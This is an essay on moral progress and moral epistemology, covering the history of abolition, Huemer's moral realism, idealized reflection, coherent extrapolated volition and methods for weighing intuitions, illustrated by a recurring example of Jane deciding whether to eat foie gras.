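People criticised slavery long before they organised against it. The Open University mentions Jean Bodin in the 1570s and Antonio Vieira in the 1650s, but says that moral and political philosophers mostly took slavery for granted. In the late 1780s a group of British campaigners set out to end their country's slave trade. According to HistPhil (2023), a blog on the history of philanthropy, people flooded Parliament with petitions and boycotted sugar grown by slaves. A conservative reaction to the French Revolution halted the movement for a time. Parliament abolished the slave trade in 1807 and slavery in 1833, after years of further campaigning in Britain and resistance by enslaved people in the colonies.

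Anderson thinks that argument among powerful people could not have done this alone. In *Learning From History with Elizabeth Anderson* (2018), a Prindle Institute for Ethics interview, she gives the example of Condorcet. He agreed that slavery violated people's rights, but he feared that immediate emancipation would wreck the economy and ruin the slaveholders. Under his plan, most people born into slavery in his day would have remained slaves for decades. Yet he wanted women to have equal rights immediately, because he thought unequal treatment violated their rights.

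Anderson concludes that the marquis was biased. Slavery and women's suffrage aren't quite alike, since giving women the vote would not have bankrupted anyone. Still, as we might expect of an aristocrat, he gave a lot of weight to what slaveholders would lose and little to the harm that decades of forced labour would do to the slaves.

Abolitionists also appealed to the Golden Rule, but this did little to settle the debate because people disagreed about how to apply it. A slaveholder could agree that he should treat others as he would wish to be treated, and then insist that slaves were content.

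American slaveholders claimed that their slaves were happier than wage workers in the North. Anderson replies that slaves kept escaping to the North, while free workers did not travel south and ask to be enslaved. This is strong evidence against the slaveholders' factual claim, and it doesn't depend on any view about whether slavery was wrong.

Escaping was one form of what Anderson calls contention, in which people complain about the rules imposed on them and disrupt life under those rules. Slaves also walked off plantations without permission and broke tools, while their allies organised petitions and boycotts. She compares these methods to the double-blind trials that scientists use to guard against wishful thinking. Moral conclusions reached through contention justify more confidence because they no longer reflect only the interests of people with power, though they could still be false.

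Comparing contention in general to a blind trial overstates how reliably contention corrects bias. A blind trial removes a bias whatever the result, but protest can also make people give way without changing their minds. Southern businesses that desegregated because boycotts were costing them money had not necessarily learned anything about justice. Slaveholders contended too, and in 1861 they went to war to keep slavery. Anderson can reply that the rules already favoured slaveholders, so nobody learned anything new from their resistance. That seems right, but it means that a protest's value depends on what people can learn from it, and its size alone is little evidence of that.

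Jane could apply the test to her dinner. Geese can't petition, and the people who decide how farmers treat them all belong to the species that eats them. Researchers could let geese choose between a farm that force-feeds them and one that doesn't, which would be a little like observing which way the runaways went. Jane would learn what geese prefer, but she would still have to decide how much their preferences count.

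### The trial of free labour

When the colonial secretary Edward Stanley proposed emancipation in 1833, he called it a "mighty experiment". Dexter Gabriel writes that emancipation freed 800,000 people, most of them in the Caribbean, on 1 August 1834. Most still had to work for their former owners as "apprentices" for several more years.

Anderson (2014) argues in *The Quest for Free Labor* that Haiti, Jamaica and the United States all experimented with free labour after slavery, and that freed people shaped what others understood by freedom when they fought over the terms. Planters wanted to know whether freed people would keep producing sugar for wages, but many freed people wanted to farm their own land instead. The economies of the British West Indies faltered in the 1840s, so the experiment looked like a failure to anyone who judged it by sugar production, though it could look like a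 success to someone who no longer had an owner. An experiment in living can show what happens under a new arrangement, but people still have to decide which results matter, and most of the moral disagreement in this case was about that decision.

The timing is also a problem for Anderson, because Parliament voted for emancipation before the West Indian trial began, so its results can't explain the vote. In a review of the historian Seymour Drescher's work, Allen Guelzo describes two earlier trials, in Haiti and Sierra Leone, as less than encouraging. Drescher thinks British abolitionists went ahead because they already agreed with Adam Smith that self-interest makes free workers more productive, even though the available figures suggested that slave labour suited certain crops and climates very well. If he is right, the British did not learn from free labour that they should abolish slavery.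 But the West Indian trial could have influenced Americans, who were still arguing about slavery and could see the results.

### Did economics or politics end slavery?

Drescher's view also conflicts with *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944), in which the historian Eric Williams argued that Britain turned against slavery when it became less valuable to the economy. If falling profits were the whole explanation, we could learn little from abolition about how people correct moral errors. Another economic explanation is that industry gave people with no stake in slavery the money and influence to press for reform. That would give us more reason to trust the abolitionists' judgment, because people with nothing to gain from a practice are in a better position to judge it.

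Christopher Leslie Brown, in *Making Sense of Moral Change*, emphasises political causes. He thinks the American Revolution and its aftermath made it possible for a group of Britons to campaign against the slave trade. In notes on an interview with him, the podcast 80,000 Hours says that many civilisations had questioned slavery, but that there was no lasting and successful moral campaign against it before the British one. On this view, abolition might well not have happened when it did, or at all.

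The philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah identifies changing ideas of honour as another cause. According to The New York Review of Books, he thinks people condemned duelling, footbinding and slavery for a long time, but this didn't change what anyone did until ideas of honour changed.

Brown and Appiah support Anderson's claim that good arguments were not enough. They give less support to her view that contention and free labour account for the rest of the change, which a single country's history couldn't establish anyway. The causes they describe can explain why people finally listened to the case against slavery, but they don't show whether that case was good. To judge that, we have to look at the case itself, which included testimony about slave ships and plantations that most people in Britain had never had to hear.

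### Wider conversations and safer lives

In *Moral Progress* (2021), Philip Kitcher argues that societies make progress by solving problems, as engineers improve a machine without aiming at a perfect one. He considers a proposed solution justified if people would accept it in an ideal discussion, where everyone affected is represented, nobody relies on factual mistakes, and all participants try to understand and accommodate one another's wishes. Real discussions fall short of this, but people can make them more inclusive and better informed.

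Anderson is less hopeful about discussion. She says that supporters of racial segregation in the American South were happy to let people talk indefinitely, because talking changed nothing. Kitcher could answer that segregationists did not meet his conditions, since they had no interest in accommodating anyone. But then something else has to make powerful people willing to accommodate others, and Anderson tries to explain what does in her account of contention. The two accounts fit together quite well, since hers describes how excluded people gain a hearing and his describes what a fair hearing would be like.

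In *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018), Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell argue that humans evolved a flexible response to strangers rather than a permanent tribalism. This response makes people hostile when strangers are likely to bring disease, violence or competition for food, and allows wider sympathies when life is safer. This would help explain why moral concern for outsiders spread in richer and healthier societies. It would also explain how leaders can reverse that change by describing a minority as vermin or carriers of disease, which makes people feel threatened even when they are safe.

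Safety might improve moral judgment by removing fear, which is a source of bias, or it might just make generosity require less sacrifice. Buchanan and Powell's theory fits both possibilities because it explains when people widen their moral concern, not whether they are right to do so.

### Is the world converging on the truth?

In *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism*, Huemer (2016) argues that moral truth best explains moral history. He defines liberalism broadly, as the view that people are moral equals, that individuals deserve respect, and that gratuitous coercion and violence are wrong. He finds that attitudes have become more liberal on war, torture, execution, slavery, women's suffrage, segregation, democracy and empire, and says it is hard to think of any issue on which they have become less so. Europe's murder rate fell from about 35 per 100,000 people a year in 1300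 to about 3. These changes fit together, have continued for centuries and have reached almost every country, so he doesn't think they happened at random.

According to Huemer, people discover moral truths slowly, as they discovered the age of the Earth. In any period, some people are slightly less biased than their neighbours and get slightly closer to the truth. John Locke argued for tolerating other religions but not atheists. Once most people accepted religious tolerance, later reformers could argue for extending it to atheists. Huemer expects reformers to win because they tend to be more rational and more influential than their opponents, often as writers or professors. Anderson's history makes that doubtful, since educated and influential people also wrote defences of slavery. Huemer himself quotes Aristotle's view that hunting people to enslave them can be just.

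His argument is stronger against the debunkers who explain all moral beliefs by evolution. Segregation ended in the American South within a generation, far too fast for genetic change. He considers whether people have genes that make them more liberal when they are well off and secure, but he sees no reason why selection would have favoured such genes, and points out that wealthy aristocrats were seldom liberal. Buchanan and Powell have since suggested that selection could have favoured them because avoiding strangers protected people when strangers were dangerous, and cooperating with strangers benefited them when they weren't. The aristocrats are still hard to explain, though many of them feared rivals and rebellions and so may not have felt secure.

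Huemer also thinks economic explanations require too many coincidences. Even if industry made slavery less profitable, something else would have had to turn people against torture and in favour of votes for women. But a single cause could have produced all these changes. Nathan Cofnas, in *A debunking explanation for moral progress* (2020), suggests that many people adopted liberal values out of self-interest, and that prosperous, orderly societies also made it easier to empathise with others. He thinks neither process leads people to moral truth.

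The number of countries that agree is weak evidence too, because their errors may not be independent. Huemer lists 49 countries that abolished slavery, but if the campaign began in Britain and spread through its empire and navy, those abolitions are closer to one independent judgment than to 49. Countries have also copied the institutions of richer and more powerful ones. If the Axis powers had won the Second World War, many governments would probably have copied Axis institutions instead.

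Huemer could fairly reply that modern science also spread partly through trade and conquest, and that this doesn't discredit physics. But people in any country can test physics by building a radio. The closest equivalent test for liberal values would be whether people keep them after they stop being useful, or after powerful countries stop promoting them.

Some moral corrections have been reversed. Slavery had largely disappeared from north-western Europe by the end of the Middle Ages, but European traders shipped around twelve million Africans across the Atlantic between the fifteenth and nineteenth centuries, according to Gresham College's *How we Learned that Slavery is Wrong*. France abolished slavery in its colonies in 1794 and restored it in 1802. Black men in the American South gained the vote after the Civil War, but white governments then took it away from most of them for more than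 half a century.

Huemer could call these setbacks in a longer trend, but the first lasted for centuries. The clearest evidence for his trend comes from about the last 250 years, when the same few countries had much of the world's wealth and power. A realist who thinks people are good at discovering moral truths would expect roughly this trend, but so would someone who thinks security and self-interest make people liberal. The trend therefore does little to favour one explanation over the other.

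### Wrongs nobody has noticed

Even if Huemer is right and people have been improving morally for centuries, they probably haven't finished, as 200 Proof Liberals' *Moral Catastrophes and Progress* (2020) points out. Evan Williams argues in *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe* (2015) that modern Western societies are probably committing some serious wrong on a huge scale without knowing it.

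Williams's first argument is inductive. Nearly every past society did terrible things that many of its members thought were right. The Romans were proud of having abolished human sacrifice, yet they kept slaves and crucified people. Williams's parents grew up when Americans took racial segregation for granted, and he thinks it would be naive to assume that his generation is the first to get everything right.

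This argument also uses present beliefs to judge the past, but the circularity matters less here. If those beliefs are correct, almost every earlier society was badly mistaken, and ours probably is too. If they are incorrect, we are mistaken about something important.

His second argument is that there are many ways to go wrong. Suppose someone is 95 percent confident that abortion is not a moral catastrophe, and equally confident about imprisonment, world poverty and twelve other issues. If the fifteen judgments are independent, the probability that all are correct is 0.95^15, or about 46 percent, so she should think it more likely than not that at least one is wrong.

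Williams thinks this figure is too optimistic, partly because some of the possible mistakes exclude one another. Society can't be punishing the same criminals both too harshly and too leniently. If all fifteen mistakes excluded one another, the chance of a catastrophe would be 15 × 0.05, or 75 percent. If instead all fifteen judgments depended on a single doubtful assumption, and so were either all right or all wrong, the chance would be only 5 percent. The real figure is hard to estimate, though moral questions as different as divorce and foreign wars probably don't all depend on one assumption.

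One of his examples is close to Jane's problem. Americans slaughter about a hundred million pigs a year. If a pig is a hundredth as conscious as a person, and the wrongness of killing is proportional to consciousness, slaughtering those pigs is morally comparable to killing a million people a year.

Williams doesn't think a society can protect itself by avoiding each possible wrong in turn, because some are opposites, such as fighting too many wars and fighting too few. He would rather it speed up research, in ethics as well as science, and keep its laws and institutions easy to change. In 1861 the United States Congress, hoping to prevent a civil war, passed a constitutional amendment that would have permanently barred the federal government from abolishing slavery. If enough states had ratified the amendment, a later Congress that recognised slavery as a catastrophe would have had no legal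 way to end it.

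## Should we defer to what we would conclude under ideal reflection?

A society that keeps its laws easy to change can correct a mistake only if people later know better. Some philosophers explain what knowing better means by imagining someone who has all the facts and thinks about them well. Jane could ask what such a person would conclude about foie gras.

A realist can treat what we would conclude under ideal reflection as a guide, because an informed and clear-headed person is more likely to notice what was already true. On a more ambitious view, an answer is right because we would reach it under ideal reflection. Most objections to ideal reflection target the ambitious view, but some also weaken the case for using the ideal as a guide.

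### An observer, an adviser and every rational agent

In 1952 the philosopher Roderick Firth proposed that to call an act wrong is to say that any ideal observer would disapprove of it. This observer knows every non-moral fact and can vividly imagine how everyone involved feels. The observer is consistent, has no personal stake or strong passions, and is otherwise a normal person. To judge foie gras, the observer would imagine the goose's experience as vividly as the diner's.

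In 1986, Peter Railton explained what is good for a person in terms of what a better-informed version of that person would advise. In his example, a traveller with an upset stomach craves milk. If the traveller knew that he was dehydrated and that milk is hard to digest, he would want his actual self to drink clear fluids instead. For morality, Railton added a viewpoint that counts everyone's interests equally.

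In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Michael Smith thought that something is desirable only if every possible agent would want it if they were fully rational, meaning that their desires could withstand all reasoned criticism. Agreement among actual people would not be enough. Even if everyone alive wanted only pleasure, that would be an accident, since they could have wanted something else.

### What no adviser could know

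A fully informed Jane would have to know what each possible life is like from the inside to advise the actual Jane on how to live. David Sobel (1994) and Connie Rosati (1995) argued that no single viewpoint can include all of this knowledge. Some experiences depend on not having had others. For example, a woman who has known only one small religious community may live with a certainty that an adviser who remembers fifty other ways of life can't recover.

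Sobel considered an adviser who lives each life in turn, forgets it before starting the next, and gets all the memories back at the end. The adviser would still have to compare the lives as one person with one character, and a timid adviser might remember with horror a sea voyage that a bold one would want to repeat. If the adviser changed enough to appreciate every life, Jane could reasonably doubt that this person still represented her.

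The objection is less serious for a single choice. An adviser on foie gras needs to know what the meal and the force-feeding are like, but not what it is like to be a nun. Even so, a goose presumably doesn't understand why the farmer is holding it or that he will soon stop, and an adviser who understands both can't fully share the goose's experience.

A being that knew all the facts might also be too strange to trust. In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith (2021) imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. This version wants to fill the world with tiny mirrored machines, for reasons no human could follow, and warns him that creating happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. He can't tell whether it has discovered something precious or has simply stopped sharing his values.

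### Why trust the ideal?

In a 2005 article, Enoch asked why anyone should prefer idealized reactions to actual ones. Someone who wants to know the time should ask a person with a good watch, because the time doesn't depend on the answer and a good watch makes the answer more likely to be right. A realist can defend Firth's observer in the same way. But if the observer's reactions are what make an act wrong, there is no independent truth that better conditions could help anyone find.

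Sobel replied that even someone who thinks value depends on desire has a reason to prefer informed desires. If Jane wants foie gras because she believes geese enjoy being force-fed, the dish she wants isn't the one she would get. Enoch was not persuaded and responded in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

Sobel's reply works well for factual mistakes. In one of Carlsmith's examples, Alfred wants his puppy to be happy but doesn't know that it is an unconscious robot. Telling him the truth would correct his desire without any further theory. But defenders of idealization usually want the adviser to be calm, empathetic and consistent as well as informed. Carlsmith asks why what we want when calm should count for more than what we want when passionate, if there is no independent truth to get wrong.

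Jane could define her ideal self by the qualities she admires now, but she may be torn about them or admire the wrong ones. She can't leave the choice to her ideal self, because she would first have to know which self is ideal. Carlsmith compares this to telling a group that disagrees about voting procedures to settle the matter by the best procedure. A self's endorsement of the process that produced it isn't enough to make it ideal either, since a person brainwashed into caring only about paperclips might be grateful for the brainwashing.

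A similar problem arises for Smith, who in 1994 expected people's moral beliefs to converge as religious influence declined and they got better at critical thinking. In *Rethinking the Moral Problem* (2024), he calls his attempt to show this a failure. He imagines two excellent philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon, who each consider the other's premises and find grounds to reject them. One ends up a utilitarian and the other a contractualist, who bases morality on principles people could agree to. To decide which of them is the ideal reasoner, Smith would have to know whose premises are credible, and he can't learn that by asking what ideal reasoners would agree on.

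Smith now hopes to derive the standard from the nature of agency. Just as a parasite can be better or worse at living off its host, an agent can be better or worse at learning about the world and satisfying its desires. Smith argues that moral requirements follow from what it is to be an agent of our reflective kind. If he is right, the ideal would have the justification Enoch asked for. But a standard for good parasites gives nobody a reason to become a good parasite, so Smith has to show that the standard for agents is different. He could say that anyone who asks for a reason is already an agent, but he would need a further argument to show that she must therefore care about being an excellent one.

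### The same experiences in a different order

Even a justified ideal of reflection may not give a single answer. Suppose Jane rates how much a goose's suffering counts on a scale from 0 to 1, and starts at 0.5. She plans to spend one month looking after geese, which will pull her towards 1, and another with a family that has made foie gras for generations, which will pull her towards 0. Whichever month comes first moves her halfway to its end of the scale. By then she is attached to her new view, so the other month moves her only a quarter of the way to the opposite end. She finishes at about 0.56 if she starts with the geese and about 0.44 if she starts with the family.

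| Order | After one month | After two months |
|---|---|---|
| Geese, then family | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| Family, then geese | 0.25 | 0.44 |

If Jane gives up foie gras whenever her rating is above 0.5, she gives it up in the first case and keeps eating it in the second. She has had both experiences in each case, so requiring full information doesn't settle which result is ideal. Repeating the experiences may not help. If each month moves her rating by half as large a fraction as the month before, a second round in the same order leaves it at 0.58 or 0.42, further apart than after the first round.

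A realist might object that an ideal reasoner wouldn't get attached to her views. If Jane treated each month as evidence and multiplied her odds accordingly, the order of the months would make no difference, just as 2 × 3 equals 3 × 2. But she would need to know how much weight to give affection for geese as evidence compared with respect for a family's craft, and that is close to what she was trying to find out.

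Carlsmith still thinks ideal reflection is useful where his possible idealized selves mostly agree. He expects very few of them to want to torture cats or eat as many bricks as they can, so doing either would be a mistake for him even if they disagree about much else. Jane, too, would probably keep condemning people who kick dogs for fun, whatever order her experiences came in. Carlsmith thinks that where her possible selves disagree, she has to choose which of them to listen to, and that she partly decides who she is by choosing.

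### Gloor's house by the lake

Gloor reaches a similar view in *The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated*. He uses "deferring to moral reflection" to mean giving one's present hunches less weight than one's idealized values. He specifies those values by imagining a reflection procedure, which consists of an environment and a strategy for using it.

His favourite environment is a comfortable place, such as a mansion by a lake, where a person has a superintelligent AI adviser and as much time as she wants. She can talk to simulated historical figures, or run copies of herself to find out what she would value if she had read the same philosophers in a different order. She can follow a conservative strategy, protecting some convictions from the start, or an open-minded one, learning as much as she can before committing to anything. At the end, she gives the adviser a precise description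 of her values.

Before Jane begins reflecting, she has to decide whether to do it alone or with others, whether to enhance her mind, and when to stop, and each choice could change her conclusions. In some environments the outside world is paused, so she would have no farms to close and might lose the sense of urgency that makes people devote their lives to a cause. She could also spend centuries in simulated pleasure and forget why she came. Or she might taste a sweet so delicious that she gave up all her other values for it and felt she had been convinced to do so.

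Gloor concludes that no strategy is best for everyone. He asks why Jane can be trusted to design her own reflection but not to form some moral convictions now. People arguably know more about cruelty than about planning experiments in virtual reality. This is a good reason for her to keep her conviction about dogs, but it doesn't help her decide about geese, because she has no conviction about them.

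One reader asked how it could be safe to form convictions while people are so confused about things like consciousness. Gloor answered that a conviction is little more than high confidence that one won't change one's mind, and that people sometimes change their minds anyway.

He also discusses people who doubt that there is a single moral truth but keep reflecting in case there is one. He thinks this makes sense for someone who is still undecided, because she has nothing to lose, but that someone with a firm moral view would risk something that matters to her as much as the truth would. More controversially, he thinks the fact that other people have different intuitions is a bad reason to distrust one's own. He acknowledges that his advice assumes moral realism is false. If realism is true, disagreement with someone equally well placed to judge is evidence of a mistake.

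Nobody can reflect under ideal conditions, so we can only predict what we would conclude if we did, using the minds we have now. In practice, we would look for facts we lack, test our intuitions, and ask people who have thought about the question for longer. Thinking about ideal reflection may remind us what to look for, but it doesn't give us a fourth source of moral conclusions.

### Can a confident realist be unsure?

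In *Moral uncertainty and moral realism are in tension*, Gloor asks how someone who is unsure what the moral facts are can be confident that they exist. He counts a view as realism only if it implies that disputed questions, such as what makes a life go well, have answers. Someone's being certain that kicking dogs is wrong shows at most that a few moral claims are nearly undeniable. To be confident about the rest, he thinks, that person would need reason to expect that sophisticated reasoners would converge under ideal conditions.

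Gloor considers an obvious counterexample. Someone who sees a big grey shape behind the bushes can be sure it is an animal without knowing whether it is a rhino or a hippo. He replies that in ethics there may be nothing more definite behind the vague impression. A cave dweller who thought of "counting and things related to it" had no settled idea of whether that included geometry. Mathematicians later developed rigorous methods that fixed what counts as mathematics, but moral philosophers have no such methods.

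That is a reason to doubt realism, but it has little to do with Jane's uncertainty. If she became sure that eating geese was wrong, philosophers would still lack a shared method, and she would have no better reason to expect them to agree. If people from many traditions had instead settled nine-tenths of their old moral disputes by argument and were still debating whether eating geese was wrong, Jane could be confident that there was an answer without knowing what it was, as mathematicians often are about an unproved conjecture. Gloor himself allows one exception of this kind, for someone who is told that realism is true by an expert she has good reason to trust.

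A realist also doesn't have to expect convergence. Smith accepts Sarah McGrath's point that some versions of realism don't require it, although he thinks realists who base morality on reason, as he does, should reject those versions. Some people can know a fact that others dispute, so moral facts on which people don't converge needn't be the unknowable kind that Gloor considers unintelligible, or at best pointless.

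So the tension Gloor describes exists only in a weaker form. If the people who have thought hardest about ethics remain uncertain and divided, that is some evidence against a moral realism on which their questions have answers, but one person's doubts about her dinner are hardly any evidence against it.

### Reflecting together

Two people might reach different values even under ideal reflection, which is a problem for anyone who wants to act on behalf of both. In 2004 the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed "coherent extrapolated volition" as a goal for a superintelligent AI. The AI would predict what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, had grown up further together, and were more like the people they wished they were. It would then act where those wishes agreed and hold back where they conflicted.

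The proposal is meant to keep today's moral errors from becoming permanent. If people in Aristotle's time had given such a machine only their stated values, it might have protected slavery. But predicting better values requires choosing a procedure, so the objections to individual ideals apply here too. Carlsmith points out that someone may be torn about what kind of person she wishes she were. Since the AI would consult only human wishes, geese would count only as much as extrapolated humans wanted them to.

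Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), and MacAskill, in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), discuss a "long reflection" that people would carry out themselves. Once humanity was safe from catastrophe, it would take time to work out what kind of future would be best before doing anything irreversible. Nobody would have to predict the outcome, and people could correct the procedure as they went. However, they would also bring their rivalries and interests to it. MacAskill thought a long reflection was unlikely but still an ideal worth approximating.

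Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill, examines whether such reflection would lead people to the same moral views. Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that most people with power would reach the correct moral view and be moved to act on it, even under good conditions. People now agree that health and wealth are worth having, but those help with almost any aim. With far better technology, someone who values only pleasure might want a life of uniform bliss, while someone who values satisfied preferences would want something very different.

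They compare reflection to walking. Two people who start from the same spot and walk ten metres are still close together, but after a hundred miles they could be very far apart. The comparison assumes that nothing draws the walkers to the same place. Two people looking for the same lake could set off in different directions and still meet there, and a realist may think good arguments similarly lead people to the same moral conclusions.

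Moorhouse and MacAskill answer that even if there is a moral truth, it may be so strange that people would avoid learning it, or would learn it and not want to act on it. If there isn't one, too many questions are left open for people to agree. Two people could both become classical utilitarians and still disagree about which experiences are best, and therefore about nearly everything worth building. AI advisers could correct factual errors and slips in reasoning, but people could choose different advisers or ignore the advice. This seems a strong case against expecting complete agreement, which Moorhouse and MacAskill think most people would need to reach a nearly ideal future by all aiming at it. It is a much weaker case against expecting the limited agreement that would help Jane, since people could settle whether force-feeding geese is wrong without agreeing on the best possible experience.

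They put more hope in bargaining. If a few people reached the right view and cared enough to act on it, they could trade with everyone else. For example, people with common-sense values might shape the Milky Way while utilitarians took the other galaxies within reach, and both groups could get nearly everything they wanted. Jane could make a smaller bargain with her neighbour, who might give up foie gras if she stopped doing something he objects to. The geese have nothing to offer, so they depend on someone like Jane to bargain for them.

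## How should intuition, reflection and agreement be weighed together?

Jane has already given up the principle that only creatures that can reason count, because it conflicted with her intuition that newborn babies count too. In 1972 the philosopher Michael Tooley defended infanticide with a subtler principle, that a being has a right to something only if it is capable of desiring it. A newborn has no conception of its own future, so it arguably can't desire to go on living, and if Tooley's principle is true, it then has no right to life. Singer's views on abortion led him to the same conclusion.

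Almost everyone finds this repugnant. Jane can't fault the logic, so she must either reject a premise that seems true to her or accept a conclusion that seems monstrous to her and to everybody she knows. Philosophers have proposed several general policies for such conflicts, which differ on what she should do.

### Ross's trust in convictions

W. D. Ross, a British philosopher of the early twentieth century, would have told her to keep her conviction. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross*, he wanted ethics to be faithful to the convictions of "thoughtful and well-educated people", which he compared to the observations scientists use as data. Sidgwick, by contrast, thought philosophers should correct common moral thinking as well as systematise it.

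Ross's favourite example was keeping a promise. In *What Makes Right Acts Right?* he observed that someone who keeps a promise usually does so just because he made it, without asking whether that will have the best consequences. *W. D. Ross's Moral Theory*, a set of course notes, describes a choice between two acts that would do equal good, only one of which would keep a promise. Ross thought people should keep the promise, so he rejected the theory that only consequences matter. He wanted a theory to fit such convictions even if it was less simple. His own theory has several basic duties, such as keeping promises, showing gratitude and not injuring others, and people have to use their judgment when these conflict.

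He accepted that some convictions are false or inconsistent. But he thought people should reject a conviction only when it conflicts with others that stand up better to reflection, and never just because a theory requires it. Jane would therefore ask whether she is surer about newborns or about Tooley's principle, and she would probably give up the principle.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ross trusted common convictions partly because he thought they contained the moral reflection of many generations. But earlier generations disagreed with Jane about infants. Plato, Aristotle and Seneca, all thoughtful and well educated, approved of killing deformed ones. Ross might have found little evidence against Tooley in the common convictions of ancient Athens.

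### Huemer's screening

In *Revisionary Intuitionism*, Huemer (2008) agrees with Ross that all moral justification ultimately comes from intuition, but he thinks common-sense morality may need large revisions. He thinks Jane should look for a substantial body of intuitions that fit together. She should discount any that are peculiar to her culture or flatter it, that favour behaviour likely to help people reproduce, or that favour her over others.

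To show why it matters that intuitions fit together, Huemer imagines a detective who interviews six witnesses to a robbery separately. Two report the same licence plate and the other four report four different ones. Most of the witnesses are wrong, but the detective can be confident in the plate that two of them reported, because if they had all been guessing at random, the chance of two naming the same wrong plate would be about one in 145 million. Huemer uses this example to answer Street's claim that people can't correct mostly mistaken values by comparing them with one another. If a third of someone's intuitions were right and the rest were wrong in unrelated ways, the right ones would stand out because they agreed with one another.

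This helps less when mistakes have a common cause. Intuitions that favour one's family, one's country and one's species also fit together well, and Huemer thinks natural selection may explain all of them. That is why he needs the other rules, which work because biases push intuitions in predictable directions, so Jane can tell which of hers are suspect. But discovering a bias doesn't show that the intuition is false. If evolution explains her horror at infanticide, she has a reason not to rely on her horror, but no evidence that infanticide is permissible.

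Huemer expects these biases to most affect intuitions about particular cases and about familiar rules, such as the one against adultery. People have strong feelings about both, and their cultures teach them what to think. The philosopher Peter Unger found that people's verdicts about cases seem to follow some very odd rules. For instance, they think it is harder to justify moving a person into an object than moving the object into the person.

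Very abstract principles stir less emotion, but people tend to judge them by typical examples and so can miss exceptions. For example, it seems obvious that if one event caused another, the second wouldn't have happened without the first. Huemer gives a counterexample in which two assassins fire at the same man. The first bullet kills him, but without it the second would have killed him a moment later.

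He is most confident in what he calls formal intuitions, which limit how moral judgments can combine but don't specify what is good or bad. One is that if one outcome is better than a second, and the second is better than a third, then the first is better than the third. Another is that if it is wrong to do A and wrong to do B, it is wrong to do both.

The second of these can be used against the common conviction that some ways of harming one person are wrong even if someone else would gain slightly more. Suppose one act would lower Tom's well-being by one unit and raise Sam's by two, while another would lower Sam's by one and raise Tom's by two. If each act harms someone in the forbidden way, each is wrong, so doing both should be wrong. But doing both leaves each man one unit better off. Huemer doesn't claim that this refutes the conviction. Its defenders could say, for example, that the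 second act stops being a forbidden harm once someone has done the first.

Formal intuitions can mislead people too. Huemer's list of especially trustworthy principles includes the principle that if it is wrong to do A and wrong to do B, it is wrong to do both. This seems true until one considers two drugs that are each dangerous alone but cure a patient together. It would be wrong to give either drug by itself but right to give both. Huemer also states a more careful version of the principle, which requires that B be wrong given that one does A, and the drugs are not a counterexample to that version.

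Huemer endorses Singer's reasons for discounting people's horror at infanticide. Evolution would have made people protective of babies, babies are small, helpless and often cute, and other societies have accepted infanticide. Huemer therefore thinks this intuition is not a strong reason to reject an otherwise acceptable theory. But Tooley's principle is a broad generalisation of the kind Huemer himself distrusts, not a formal intuition. A patient in a deep coma is a problem for it, because she can't desire anything tonight but surely has a right to life. Tooley could revise the principle to cover her, but he would then be relying on an intuition about a particular case.

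### A theory as a curve

In *Why Health Is Not Special*, Hanson (2002) compares moral theorising to fitting a curve to data points that contain errors. The data are people's intuitions about cases, the curve is a set of moral principles, and an error is any gap between an intuition and the moral truth. Beckstead (2013) develops the idea in his doctoral dissertation and insists that it is more than an analogy.

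Suppose Jane rates from 0 to 10 how wrong it would be to force-feed a goose for one to five weeks. The table compares her ratings with the best-fitting straight line and with the simplest polynomial curve through every point.

| Weeks | Jane's rating | Straight line | Curve through every point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2.2 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 3.6 | 3 |
| 3 | 7 | 5.0 | 7 |
| 4 | 5 | 6.4 | 5 |
| 5 | 8 | 7.8 | 8 |
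| 6 | not rated | 9.2 | 47 |

The curve matches all her ratings but predicts 47 for six weeks, on a scale that stops at 10. Statisticians call this overfitting. The line makes a sensible prediction, but it implies that her rating for three weeks was two points too high. Perhaps that description came with a photograph of the goose, which raised her rating.

To choose between them, Jane multiplies each one's prior probability by how probable it makes her ratings. Suppose she initially considered the line ten times as probable as the curve, and her errors are independent and normally distributed. If their standard deviation is one point, her ratings are about 25 times as probable on the curve as on the line, so she should favour the curve by about 2.5 to one. If it is two points, they are only about 2.2 times as probable on the curve, so she should favour the line by about 4.5 to one. The larger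 the errors she expects in her intuitions, the stronger her case for a simple theory that overrides some of them; in these terms, Ross expected small errors.

That conclusion depends on Jane having favoured the simpler theory to begin with. Beckstead says only that someone who expects more error should rely more on prior beliefs, which may include a preference for simplicity. If Jane had started out thinking that morality was complicated, distrusting her intuitions would have pushed her back towards that view.

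Fitting a line also can't correct an error that affects every rating. If Jane's upbringing made her rate everything done to geese two points too low, the line would be two points too low and fit just as well. Hanson's solution is to identify a whole class of suspect intuitions, fit principles to the others, and extend those principles to the suspect cases. He proposed this for health care, where he thinks people's intuitions evolved partly to show loyalty to their allies.

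He suspects an intuition of error if it arose from unusual circumstances or if it favours a person or their group without their realising it. He thinks an intuition like "Keep your promises" might evolve in most intelligent social creatures, which makes it more trustworthy and supports Ross's view. Jane could set aside her intuitions about animals that people eat and extend principles from her judgments about people and dogs. But she would still have to choose between a principle about mammals and one about anything that feels pain, and only the second covers geese.

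The model supports Tooley less than it might seem to. Beckstead advises people to judge a theory by whole classes of cases and not to reject it over a few counterexamples, so Jane might treat her horror at infanticide as a single outlier. But that outlier would be very far from the curve. Suppose she rates the wrongness of killing a newborn at 10 and a theory implies a rating of 1. If her errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of two points, her rating is about 25,000 times less probable on that theory than on one that implies a 10.

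She can't dismiss such a strong reaction as ordinary noise, but she might suspect a bias. If she thinks there is even a one in twenty chance that some bias could have put her rating anywhere on the scale, the factor falls from 25,000 to about 39, which is still a lot for an argument to overcome.

### Common sense as a starting point

Beckstead thinks people's judgments about both cases and principles are less reliable than most people believe, but he still recommends starting from common opinion. In *Common sense as a prior*, a blog post about belief in general, he advises people to believe what a broad coalition of trustworthy people would believe if they had the same evidence and were trying to be accurate. He would choose them by signs of trustworthiness that many people accept, such as academic or business success, so that nobody can simply pick people like themselves.

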